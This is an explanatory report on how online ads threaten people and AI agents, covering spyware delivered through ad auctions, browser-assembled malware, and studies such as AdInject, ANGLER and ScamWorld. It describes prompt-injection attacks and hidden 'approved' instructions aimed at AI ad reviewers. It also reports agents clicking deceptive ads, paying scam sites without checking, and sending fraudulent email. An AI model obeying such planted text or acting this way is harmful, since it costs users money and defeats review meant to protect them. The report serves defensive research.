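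At the end of 2025, few places besides Taiwan and Singapore required platforms to verify every advertiser. Hong Kong had only a voluntary charter. The EU's Digital Services Act required transparency about ads, and the European Commission had asked Meta how it was managing the risk of scams. Meta estimated that being held liable for users' losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. Google had extended its own verification rules for financial advertisers to Ireland, New Zealand, South Korea and Thailand from November 2024, according to PPC Land.

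Taiwan's 2025 fine of about $590,000 for four violations was tiny for Meta. The threat of fines still worked because they applied to each ad, so the total could grow faster than the income from the ads.

### Warnings that somebody has to read

Verification applies to whoever pays for the ad, so it works the same way whether a person or an AI agent sees it. The other safeguards of this period depend more on the viewer. A person can open the box with the advertiser's name and wonder why a Hong Kong company is offering Facebook support. An agent could read the same box but might never open it unless its developer had told it to.

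Labels in the ad itself are easier for an agent to use, provided the platform adds them. In late 2025, Google promised to label ads from unofficial visa services as not coming from a government website. *Google promised to label ads for unofficial visa providers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found the label on only 8% of the ads for services that overcharged.

Fake support lines usually need a person who will pick up the phone, but fake shops don't. *ScamWorld* points out that an agent shopping for a user would see the same false ALDI pages. An agent might be better than a hurried shopper at checking whether the domain belongs to ALDI. It could also report every suspicious ad it found, although Google's response to the AdLens researchers suggests that more reports alone would achieve little.

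Agents may also affect which ads their users see. According to Meta's documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to be shown more of them, because the system treats a click as a sign of interest. An agent that clicked on such ads while comparing prices through its user's account could cause the user to be shown more of them.

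## 2024 to 2026: spyware delivered through ad exchanges

Ad auctions let a buyer show an ad to a single person. That is enough for somebody who wants to spy on a particular journalist, unlike the scammers who rented advertising accounts or ran fake ALDI shops, who needed many people to see their ads.

Companies were reportedly selling such attacks before anybody had publicly documented one in use. According to The Conversation, Haaretz reported that the Israeli company Insanet could deliver spyware through ad networks and had the Israeli government's approval to sell the technology. CyberInsider reports that internal documents from another spyware seller, Intellexa, described a product called Aladdin that infected a phone as soon as an ad appeared on its screen.

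On 15 October 2026, Confiant and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published parallel investigations of an Israeli company called Discover-Tech. The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* calls its findings the first public confirmation of "zero-click mercenary spyware delivered via targeted ads". Private companies sell mercenary spyware, mostly to governments, and "zero-click" means that the victim does not have to do anything. Somebody had chosen the victims in this case, whereas exploit kits, which had also infected computers without a click, usually attacked anyone with the right vulnerable software.

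### The attack on Al Jazeera

Discover-Tech presented itself as the operator of a demand-side platform. The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* reports no evidence that the company did any legitimate advertising. Its main product, Controlium, let spyware companies profile millions of devices and attack selected ones. One alleged customer was Candiru, an Israeli-founded spyware company that the US Commerce Department blacklisted in 2021 and that now operates as Integrity Labs.

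An attacker could use the auctions to find a target before attacking. A bid request can include the device's advertising identifier, its network address and sometimes its precise location. The identifier lets a buyer recognise the same phone across auctions, though it doesn't name the owner. Arielle Garcia of the watchdog Check My Ads told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) that a buyer can collect this data without winning an auction. If a phone spends every working day at a news organisation's offices, its owner probably works there, and the attacker can then bid only for ad space on that phone.

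When Discover-Tech won, its ad loaded in the target's app or browser. Al Jazeera's network logs show devices repeatedly contacting Discover-Tech's domains, then a Candiru server known as a validator, and then a server that Candiru used to control infected devices. A validator generally checks that a device is the intended one, so that the attacker does not waste attack code on the wrong target or reveal it to a researcher.

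Press reports disagree about the number of victims. *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) refers to at least 45 journalists. *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (Heer, 2026) quotes a CBC News reference to at least 45 infected devices. The Citizen Lab's figure is for devices, not people, and one journalist could have owned several. *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the figure counts devices targeted in 2024 and 2025, not confirmed infections.

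### What the researchers confirmed and what they inferred

The Citizen Lab has direct evidence for the main steps of the attack. Besides the logs, it recovered a Windows program file from a compromised Al Jazeera device. The file contained the addresses of control servers that matched the researchers' technical profile of Candiru. Discover-Tech had also left Controlium's source code, some login records and nearly four billion bidding records where outsiders could read them.

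*Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026) makes clear that other conclusions are inferences. The researchers infer that Discover-Tech existed mainly to connect spyware companies with the ad market, and that particular Controlium accounts belonged to Candiru and two other companies, Bindecy and Intelos. The ads sent millions of devices to certain domains, probably so that Candiru could profile them, but nobody has shown what Candiru did with the data. The attribution of the Al Jazeera attack to Candiru "with high confidence" is the researchers' judgement, not a court's.

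Discover-Tech bid on 3.77 billion ad views in four months, across almost 200,000 apps and websites, but these figures are a poor measure of infections. A bidder loses many auctions, and most of the ads that appeared probably infected nobody. Confiant found signs that the ads had appeared on networks belonging to the US Department of Defense, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Criminal Court. According to Smalley, the researchers did not say how many officials' devices the spyware had compromised. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Zero-click spyware uses ads to target reporters* calls this kind of attack extremely unusual.

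### How an approved company went unnoticed

Google and IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, had listed Discover-Tech as an approved vendor for almost six years. Both removed it in early October 2026, shortly before the Citizen Lab published its report, and several other ad platforms also cut it off. Eight of the 13 organizations the Citizen Lab questioned did not answer by its deadline, including Discover-Tech, Candiru, IAB Europe and Microsoft's advertising business. Al Jazeera told CBC News that it "strongly condemns the targeting of our staff with mercenary spyware".

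An earlier 404 Media investigation traced how data from ad auctions reached spy firms and their government clients. After the reporters contacted Google and PubMatic, another ad company, both cut off a firm involved.

The alleged attacker, Discover-Tech, was itself the demand-side platform, which normally checks who is paying for an ad. A sellers.json file would not have helped because it identifies sellers, and a buyers.json file might not have helped because Discover-Tech would have written it. An identity check would have found a real company using its own name. A closer look at who ran the company might have raised suspicions, since the Citizen Lab says that a co-founder of two surveillance firms sat on Discover-Tech's board from 2020 to 2025.

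Ad reviewers had little to find because, according to Smalley, Discover-Tech avoided giving the companies that served its ads any malicious code, or even a pointer to it. Its system ran the harmful script when an identified target opened a page with the ad, so a reviewer who loaded the same ad would presumably have received nothing dangerous.

Readers had nothing unusual to report either. Much of the Citizen Lab's evidence came from a victim's network logs and from Discover-Tech's carelessness with its servers. If Al Jazeera had kept no logs, the researchers might have known what Controlium was for but been unable to show that it had worked.

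### SourTrade and the malware that arrives in pieces

Discover-Tech hid its attack from reviewers by sending it to very few people. SourTrade, a campaign that Confiant described in July 2026, attacks far more people but never sends them a complete malicious program.

According to Confiant's *SourTrade*, the campaign has been running since late 2024. Its ads imitate TradingView, a service for following share prices, and two cryptocurrency brands, Solana and Luno. The ads target traders in 12 countries, including Japan, Brazil and Great Britain. The landing pages use cloaking to show likely victims a convincing copy of the real service.

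SourTrade's page fetches instructions for assembling a program, and the visitor's browser carries them out. An ordinary malicious page would offer the finished program, which a scanner could compare with a list of known malware.

1. The browser downloads a clean copy of Bun, a legitimate program that runs JavaScript, from a separate server.
2. It generates a long series of random-looking bytes from a starting value that changes between sessions.
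3. It combines parts of both with fragments that came with the instructions, including the attackers' own code, and builds a Windows program in memory.
4. It saves the program as a download that appears to come from the landing page's own domain.

All of this happens during one visit to the page, but the malware does nothing until somebody runs the downloaded file.

The random-looking bytes can give every victim a different file, so a list of known malicious files is of little use. In one example Confiant published, this padding came to about 665 million bytes, more than four-fifths of the file, compared with about 115 million from Bun. Confiant does not explain why there was so much padding. One possible reason is that some security scanners skip very large files.

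Confiant says security tools see only clean components, which slightly overstates the case. Its analysis shows that the assembly instructions included the attackers' code in encoded fragments, so a tool that recognised the format could flag them. Security software could also catch the complete program on the victim's computer. But someone who examined only the network log would find a legitimate copy of Bun and could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong.

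According to Confiant's *Understanding SourTrade*, the campaign appears to be one of the first large ones to build malware in the browser. Until the end of April 2026, the download passed through a helper page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the file's recorded origin showed this. By that summer, the method had changed so that the recorded origin showed only the landing page and not the second server.

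### Why sampling misses a narrow campaign

Reviewing a copy of an ad works if viewers all get much the same ad. That is often roughly true of ads aimed at everybody, but the purpose of Discover-Tech's service was to treat a few viewers differently.

Suppose an exchange could examine one in every 10,000 ad views, chosen at random, exactly as the viewer received it. It would examine about 100 views from a scam campaign with a million views. A spyware campaign that attacked 45 devices ten times each would produce only 450 harmful views, and the exchange would have about a 4% chance of examining any of them. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to examine about one view in 150. According to the Citizen Lab, the auctions process hundreds of billions of bids and ad sales a day, so checking at that rate would take an enormous amount of work.

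Real scanners are at a greater disadvantage than this. A scanner loads its own copy of the ad on its own machine, which is not one of the 45 devices, so it can load the ad any number of times without receiving the attack. Blocking software on the publisher's page does run on the target's device, but it still has to recognise attack code that may be new.

Both Heer and the Citizen Lab want changes outside the scanning process. The Citizen Lab calls on ad companies to vet and audit their business partners regularly, and to hold those partners responsible for their own suppliers. These checks could catch a company like Discover-Tech even if none of its ads looked harmful. Heer wants to ban ads that target people by their behaviour. If bid requests contained no device identifiers, an attacker would have to buy many more ads to reach one person, which would cost more and leave more evidence. Removing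 the identifiers would not prevent the attack altogether, because the attacker's server would still receive the network address of each device that loaded the ad, and the attacker could choose victims at that point.

### Whether an ad could single out an AI agent

Attackers can also choose victims by their software, as earlier attackers did with exploit kits. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes a criminal operation that buys large numbers of ads to attack iPhones. Between May and November 2026, Roshan and Stein, both researchers at Confiant, linked it to more than 480 ad domains and to targets in over 47 countries. When somebody taps one of the ads and gets past the cloaking, a script reads the phone's iOS version and picks one of up to four exploit kits. The kits can steal passwords, messages and the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets.

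MoldyRoost needs that first tap, but after it, loading the landing page is enough to compromise a vulnerable phone. Some of the attack files for newer versions of iOS were missing from source code the criminals left exposed, so it is unclear whether every option worked. Two of the kits, Coruna and DarkSword, belong to families that customers of surveillance companies had used earlier. Attacks built for governments can evidently reach ordinary criminals, who have less reason to limit themselves to a small number of targets, such as journalists.

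Attackers could probably single out machines running AI agents in the same way, though none of these investigations found anyone doing so. Aladdin could choose its targets by public IP address, and the address ranges of the large cloud companies, where many agents run, are publicly known. A buyer could bid only on requests from those ranges, or only on requests from a browser version that a particular agent is known to use.

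Ads seem to reach machines in data centres. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* cites log files and invoices suggesting that ad companies billed advertisers for ads shown to bots that openly identified themselves. Some of these bots and some of their network addresses were on the industry's own lists of non-human traffic.

A zero-click attack would exploit the agent's browser, so it would not have to deceive the agent's model, which might never read the ad. If the browser had the right flaw, the attacker might get any passwords or payment details on the machine. SourTrade's method would require the agent to run the file, which an agent with permission to install software could do.

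An attacker who targeted cloud addresses to reach AI agents would also reach the scanners that cloaking services try to avoid, and would need a reliable way to tell the two apart. An agent running at home in its user's own browser shares the household's network address, so an ad aimed at that address could just as easily reach the user.

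## 2025 to 2026: experiments that show ads to AI agents

Unlike spyware that attacks the browser, an ordinary ad or scam works on an agent only if the model acts on it. Since 2025, researchers have been testing when models do so. They wrote the ads and built or copied the websites themselves, so their results cover only what happens after an ad reaches an agent.

### Ordinary ads on a hotel site and a news site

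For *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a hotel booking site with a banner ad and a sponsored listing among the ordinary hotels. They gave four agents ten requests, such as a Valentine's Day trip, the cheapest romantic holiday or a hotel in Paris, and repeated each request ten times. Three of the agents ran on Browser Use, open-source software that passes a page's structure to a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Their models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The fourth agent, OpenAI's Operator, worked mainly from screenshots.

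In 100 runs each, GPT-4o and Claude both clicked the banner ad 59 times, Operator 47 times and Gemini 29 times. They clicked the sponsored listing less often, from never for Claude to 20 times for Operator. Most banner clicks led to a booking. The banner accounted for 56 of GPT-4o's 84 completed bookings, 51 of Claude's 70 and 29 of Gemini's 43.

This doesn't show that the banner changed the agents' choices. The banner promoted a romantic luxury stay in Paris, and most of the requests were for something romantic. The advertised hotel also appeared in the ordinary listings, and every version of the site had a banner, so nobody knows how often the agents would have booked that hotel without one. When the request was for something cheap, they nearly always booked a €139 hotel that the banner did not promote.

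In another version of the site, Stöckl and Nitu put the banner's text inside an image and placed a clickable button over it. GPT-4o's banner clicks fell from 59 to 18 and Claude's from 59 to 27, but Gemini's rose from 29 to 47. Claude still chose the advertised hotel from the ordinary listings 24 times, each time justifying the choice with details from the banner, so it had evidently read the ad without clicking the button.

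Words inside a picture could also affect an agent's choice. After the researchers added a mention of Valentine's Day to the picture in the sponsored listing, Claude booked that hotel in 8 of 20 runs with Valentine's Day requests and Operator chose it in 12 of 20, both up from none.

In *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl found a much sharper difference between pictures and page code. They copied the website of the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung and tested the same three models with Browser Use. Banners on both sides of the page advertised subscriptions, and the researchers varied how the banners were marked as clickable. The table shows how many of ten runs included a click on a side banner.

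| What the banner contained | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A picture inside a link | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A picture of a button, inside a link | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A real button in the page code | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| A text description positioned off-screen | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The first and last versions would have looked the same to a person. Gemini clicked in all ten runs even when the page told screen readers to skip the hidden text. A human reviewer could therefore approve the picture in such an ad without seeing the words that make an agent click. Operator, which did not read the page code, never clicked the side banners.

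The agents also made purchases. One task was to find sweepstakes and sign up for them, and the prompt included fictitious card details. The site's only sweepstake came with a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude bought the subscription in all ten runs and Gemini in seven. The request and the card details gave them some authority to pay, but a careful assistant would have checked with the user first.

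None of the three agents bought a subscription just to read a paywalled article. All three also refused a cookie notice that used blatant pressure, although Claude and Gemini always accepted a plain one that they could have ignored. The agents seem to have paid for the sweepstake because payment looked like a necessary step in the user's task.

### AdInject

*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on the same idea. The researchers assume that the attacker buys an ad and can use only static text, images and a link, with no code. The attacker does not know which agent will see the ad or what its user has asked for. The researchers wrote an ad that described itself as an obstacle to the agent's task and its button as the way to remove that obstacle.

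They tested the ad on 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a collection of test websites for agents, and repeated each experiment three times. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent clicked.

| How the agent read the page | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accessibility tree | 73% | 38% | 31% |
| Accessibility tree and screenshot | 94% | 67% | 67% |
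| Screenshot with numbered elements | 94% | 53% | 40% |

Screenshots made the AdInject attack more effective, although the newspaper experiment might suggest otherwise. AdInject's button was a real element in the page code, so every agent could find it. The ad was also a pop-up, and a screenshot showing it on top of the page may have made its claim more believable.

The wording mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues used an ordinary coffee ad instead, neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.7 clicked it. Both also ignored an ad that ordered them to abandon their instructions. GPT-4o clicked a false virus warning, the trick that had worked on newspaper readers in 2009, in 21% of runs, and Claude 3.7 clicked it in 1%. The hotel banner probably did better than the coffee ad because it offered what the user wanted, whereas AdInject's ad only claimed that the agent could not continue without it.

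The attack worked in several formats. GPT-4o clicked a banner version in 77% of runs and a sidebar version in 81%, but it clicked a pop-up in only 38% of runs when the pop-up covered 4% of the screen instead of 8%. The attacker could also ask a language model to guess, from a site's home page, what visitors usually wanted to do there. Adding those guesses to the ad's text raised Claude 3.7's click rate from 38% to 64% when Claude read only the accessibility tree. A real attacker could plausibly do this, because advertisers can often choose the sites where their ads appear.

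Wang and colleagues used the ad's text to mislead agents and did not test deceptive images. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a related attack that alters the image within the commercial part of a page to steer the agent's next action.

Most warnings in the prompt did little. GPT-4o still clicked in more than 92% of runs when the prompt warned about irrelevant content or said not to interact with ads. The model may have classified the click as dismissing an ad rather than responding to one. The only warning that helped much named the exact button, whose wording a real defender would not know in advance. That warning cut the rate to 57% when the researchers put it beside the user's request, but only to 89% when they put it in the developer's instructions.

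Some agents were harder to fool. On browser tasks from OSWorld, another test collection, GPT-4o clicked in 78% to 96% of runs, depending on the tasks and how it read the page. UI-TARS, a model built to operate computers, clicked in 22% to 24%.

### What happens after the click

AdInject counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the ad. The test software then closed the ad, and the agent could continue its task on the same page. Given the accessibility tree and a screenshot, GPT-4o completed 46% of its tasks with the ad and 45% without it. A real ad would have opened the attacker's page, where the agent might not have recovered so easily. Wang and colleagues argue that the rest of an attack would be fairly simple on that page, because the attacker controls everything the agent reads there.

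An experiment from February 2025 only partly supports that argument. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, attacked Anthropic's Computer Use agent through posts on Reddit. They built a shop website for a fictitious refrigerator and wrote posts that told agents to go there. Agents that started from a post gave the fake shop a credit card number in ten out of ten trials. When the researchers gave the agent the shop's address directly, it refused or failed in all ten. The agent seems to have trusted the shop more when the link came from a familiar site.

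Agents might extend the same trust to an ad on a reputable news site, since the ad also puts an outsider's words on a page the agent has reason to visit. But agents may be more suspicious of ads than of posts, and this experiment did not compare the two. Some of the Reddit posts imitated ads for the refrigerator, with pictures, but plain text with a link worked best.

The researchers also used similar posts to get the agent to download and run an unknown program, and to send fraudulent emails from its user's account. Each attack worked in ten out of ten trials, counting only agents that had already reached a post. For the email attack, the researchers had put the user's login details in the agent's instructions. They had also broken into MultiOn, another commercial agent, but it went offline before they could measure how often the attacks worked.

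A scam page can work on an AI agent without giving it special instructions. *ScamWorld* tested six recent models, mostly smaller and faster ones, on 363 rebuilt scam websites. The models completed the harmful step, such as a payment, on 11% to 35% of the sites. In one case, an agent sent a $150 rental deposit to a private owner, although the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent.

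When the models were told to look around a site and decide whether it was legitimate, they identified 88% to 100% of the scams. During a task, however, some noticed a problem and went ahead anyway, sometimes treating the user's request as permission to accept the site's terms. The models were more cautious with passwords and cryptocurrency wallets than with payments.

The researchers had to add a visible sign of fraud to about half of the sites, because the original fraud became apparent only after payment. Agents might therefore do worse on the real sites. The tests also began on the scam site, so they leave out the first half of an attack that starts with an ad, which AdInject measures.

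### Whether an ad network would have stopped it

Wang and colleagues inserted their ads through the browser's developer tools, so no ad network reviewed them. The ads also became part of the page itself, whereas a network's ads usually sit in a separate frame that some agents cannot read. The click rates therefore apply to agents that can see the ad, and a real campaign would reach fewer agents.

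A reviewer might well reject an ad that pretends to be one of the page's own controls. Cloaking the landing page would not hide the deception, which is in the ad's text. But an attacker could swap in the deceptive text after approval, as other attackers have done with pictures. Review also misses some obvious deceptions, as AdLens found in Google's archive.

### How newer models respond

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were old by late 2026, and several newer models resist web attacks much better. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, manually rewrote attacks from earlier studies and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 attempts on multi-step browsing tasks succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. The count excludes a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment and on which two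 attacks appeared to succeed. Claude resisted even when its instructions told it to follow any notice on the page, so its resistance apparently came from training.

In Anthropic's own tests, which Saban cites, attackers who could make several attempts succeeded with injected web content in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6.

Saban's attacks were probably weaker than the originals. Researchers had used software to optimise the wording of some originals and had often not released the results, so Saban could only approximate them. An automated attack also failed in all 100 runs, but it had at most five tries at each combination of task and attack. The resistance was specific to web pages. When malicious instructions came in a file for a coding agent, the best attack succeeded in all 40 runs against Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4.

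None of those tests used ads. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested ads and other kinds of attack on nine simulated websites modelled on services such as Skyscanner and Walmart. A typical malicious ad offered a shortcut or an assistant for the agent's task. If the agent clicked, the next page tried to get it to do something its user had not requested, such as send a message, change a setting or make a purchase. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the unwanted change was still in effect at the end. The table shows the results for ads alone.

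| Model | Clicked the ad | Carried out the attacker's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 55.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.8% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.8% | 0.0% |

At most about half of GPT-4o's clicks, and one in seven of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, led to the attacker's goal, so counting clicks overstates the damage. But the agents never left the simulated website, and the attacker might have succeeded more often with a page entirely under their control.

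The two most resistant models and the most vulnerable one, GLM-5V-Turbo, are all from 2026. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on which company's model runs the agent, and an attacker who buys an ad can hope that some visitors use a vulnerable model.

There could also be some risk even where no attack succeeded. Each model had 900 runs, spread over five kinds of attack. If a fifth of the runs used ads, zero successes in 180 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%, which could produce many victims in a campaign with millions of views. The attacks improved during the test because a program rewrote them in response to earlier results. Real advertisers can do something similar, since they can see which of their ads get clicks.

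Huang and colleagues compared runs with an attack to runs without one, but not to runs with harmless ads. Their results therefore don't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the malicious ads or would have ignored any ad. An agent that ignored all ads would be safer from these attacks but would also miss honest offers.

Some agents may appear to resist manipulation only because they lack skill. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) describes manipulative pop-ups on copies of 26 real websites. The pop-ups succeeded less often there than on simpler test pages, mainly because the agents could not cope with the complicated layouts. Excluding those failures, the pop-ups succeeded more than 70% of the time. A more capable agent without better judgement might therefore be easier to exploit.

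A defence that works well against known attacks may still fail against new ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested add-on defences for an agent that used a small open model. With no defence, the agent clicked 71.8% of the pop-ups in an older benchmark, and four of the defences cut this to between 0% and 7.3%. The study's own, less explicit attack pages still compromised the agent about 92% of the time with such defences in place.

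### Influence without instructions

Training a model to distrust instructions on a page does not help if the attack contains no instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates one such attack on three real products, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. These agents number the elements of a page in a predictable order, so an attacker can plant text that imitates the numbering. The agent then clicks the wrong element. The demonstration used planted page content, not ads.

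In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) designed a subtler attack for product listings. The seller truthfully states that a product does not contain a certain ingredient. The ingredient is imaginary, and the seller has published pages linking it to serious illness. An agent that looks up the unfamiliar word finds those pages and, to protect its user, gives a lower rating to every competing product that lacks the same statement.

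They tested this on seven-item lists of beauty products, food supplements, jobs or rental homes. When a simulated search returned the false warning, Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more likely to put the attacker's item in their top two in most categories. GPT-5.4 and the Grok models mostly did not. In separate tests, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones from the same company to search for the invented word, so their more thorough research exposed them to the attack.

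The simulation skipped the difficult step of getting the false pages into real search results. Davidson and colleagues, however, expect this to be fairly easy, because no genuine pages would compete with them in searches for an invented word. They also note that the listing complies with rules written to protect human readers, such as bans on false claims and on disparaging competitors. A reviewer who checked only the listing would find a true statement about the seller's own product. The reviewer would have to search for the ingredient, as the agent does, to find the rest of the attack.

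## 2025 to 2026: hidden instructions found on live pages and in ads

Researchers created the ads in AdInject and ANGLER, but security companies have also found hidden instructions for AI models on live web pages. The instructions on one page were apparently written for an ad reviewer.

### A scam page with a message for its reviewer

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Visitors who clicked to apply the discount saw a "Buy Now" button that led to a shop on another site. The page's code also contained hidden text written for an AI system that checks ads. The text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the ad, and repeated the word "approved".

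In March 2026, Unit 42 published a full analysis, in which it counted 24 attempts on the page to deliver this message. Some of the text had a font size of zero, some was white on a white background, and some sat far outside the visible area. One script waited before decoding a scrambled message and adding it to the page, so a scanner that read only the original code would have missed it. Other attempts used lookalike letters from other alphabets or repeated the command in several languages. One imitated the end of the reviewer's data record and added a new entry with a favourable verdict.

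The attackers labelled the attempts in the code as numbered layers, which suggests that they were working through a list of known tricks. They probably included 24 because they did not know which would work.

Unit 42 believes this is the first reported case of its kind, but it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad reviewer. It also doesn't name any ad platform that reviewed the page or ran an ad for it. The page is good evidence that somebody tried to influence an AI reviewer, but it does not show how often such attempts work.

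Like cloaking, hidden instructions are a way to get a scam past review, but the scammer does not have to recognise the reviewer. The scammer can show everyone the same page, because the hidden text is meant to change the reviewer's verdict. Loading the page through a home connection in the right country, which helps against cloaking, would make no difference.

Shoppers would not complain about hidden instructions, because they cannot see them, but anyone who opens the page's code can find them. An honest shop has no reason to write "approved" in letters of zero size, so a platform could reject the page for doing so without working out whether the glasses are a scam.

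### How language models review ads

Google's older ad review systems learned from examples that people had labelled. Luo, Qiao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* that such systems often struggle to keep up with new ads and changing rules. A language model can work from the written rule instead. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how a platform puts its written policy into the model's prompt along with the content to review, so it only has to edit the text to change the policy.

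Running a large model on every ad was too slow and expensive for Google in 2024. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that grouped similar ads, used the model to review one ad from each group and copied the decision to the others. The system cut the number of reviews by a factor of more than 1,000 and caught twice the share of violations that an older model did. Copying decisions can also spread mistakes, so an attacker who fooled the model about one ad might get a whole group of similar ads approved.

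In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Meta researchers Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) tested a two-model reviewer designed to find ads whose landing pages do not deliver what the ads promise.

1. The first model receives the ad's words, pictures and video, together with text and screenshots from the landing page.
2. It writes a summary of what the ad promises and another of what the landing page offers. Its instructions forbid it to judge whether they match.
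3. The second model reads the two summaries and the policy, and decides whether the ad is misleading.

The researchers tested the system on about 2,000 ads, weighted to reflect how common each kind is in practice. After training, it caught 93% of the misleading ads and cleared 81% of the honest ones. A single model without special training caught 97% but cleared only 52%. Because even the trained system wrongly flagged about one honest ad in five, honest advertisers also have a motive to learn which wording is more likely to pass review.

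Almost everything the first model reads comes from the advertiser, so an advertiser can address instructions to an automated ad reviewer much as it could to a shopping agent. Both have difficulty separating commands from data, a problem that *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes for the advertising trade. Attacking the reviewer may be easier, because it only has to give the wrong verdict, while a shopping agent has to click, fill in forms and pay before the attacker earns anything.

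Dividing the work between two models should help, because the second model never reads the landing page. Hidden text would have to make the first model write a false summary. The system also examines several copies of each landing page and flags the ad if any of them seems misleading, so the hidden text would have to work on every copy. But Ahmed and colleagues did not test this kind of attack or mention it among the limitations of their method.

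A reviewer with both the page's text and a screenshot could look for words that appear only in the text. That would expose zero-size letters but also flag harmless material, such as picture descriptions for blind users. Short video ads need further checks because they combine pictures, speech and text, which gives an advertiser more places to put a message for the reviewer. *BLM-Guard* (2026) presents a model that reviews such ads.

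### Twenty-two techniques and four levels of severity

Unit 42 found 22 techniques on the glasses page and other live sites and divided them into two groups. Delivery methods put the instructions where a model will read them, usually hidden from people. Jailbreak methods disguise or word the instructions so that filters miss them and the model follows them.

Most attackers used simpler techniques. About 85% of the jailbreak methods were social engineering, such as presenting a command as a security update or a compliance test. The most common delivery method, at 38%, was ordinary visible text, sometimes in a page's footer, where few people look.

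Unit 42 also rated each attack's severity by what the attacker was trying to achieve.

| Severity | What the attacker wants | Example from a live site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Useless output or wasted computing time | A request to print the word "cabbage" millions of times |
| Medium | A biased judgement | A personal site that asks hiring software to rate its owner as extremely qualified |
| High | Money, or approval for a harmful page | The military glasses page |
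| Critical | Destroyed data, leaked secrets or a crashed system | A comment that asks the model to delete its database |

The scale doesn't account for the chance of success, so a one-line joke about deleting a database ranks above a carefully built scam. The most common goal was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5%. Unit 42 published these shares without totals, so 9.5% could mean a handful of pages or a great many.

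Several of the pages rated high could affect people whose agents shop for them. One offered a "limited" pair of running shoes for $45, with off-screen text that presented the purchase as an urgent test. Two others contained instructions for the agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. A page for an AI service loaded a script meant to make the agent subscribe its user to a paid plan. Unit 42 found all of these on ordinary websites rather than in ads, though an ad could link to any of them.

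### What scans of archived pages found

Google searched for hidden instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, and described the search in a post that Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* dates to 23 April 2026. Software first looked for typical phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by whether it fit the page's subject, and people checked the results. The second step was necessary because most of the pages with these phrases were research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection.

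Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone. Others promoted a business or tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by leading them to a page of text that never finished loading. Some were meant to help readers, for example by adding context to AI summaries. Unit 42 similarly begins its article by asking AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses.

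Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but did not publish the counts, so the increase could be dozens of cases or thousands. The archive's size also varies from month to month, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for this. Most of the malicious cases were crude and seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, but it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

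Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches, largely by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The search missed unfamiliar wording, most other languages and text inside pictures, so the true number is higher.

The team collected 15,387 injections, including some from two search engines for internet-connected servers. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to prevent the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 to expose AI bots. About 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, website or person, and only 13 to steal data. Some had more than one purpose.

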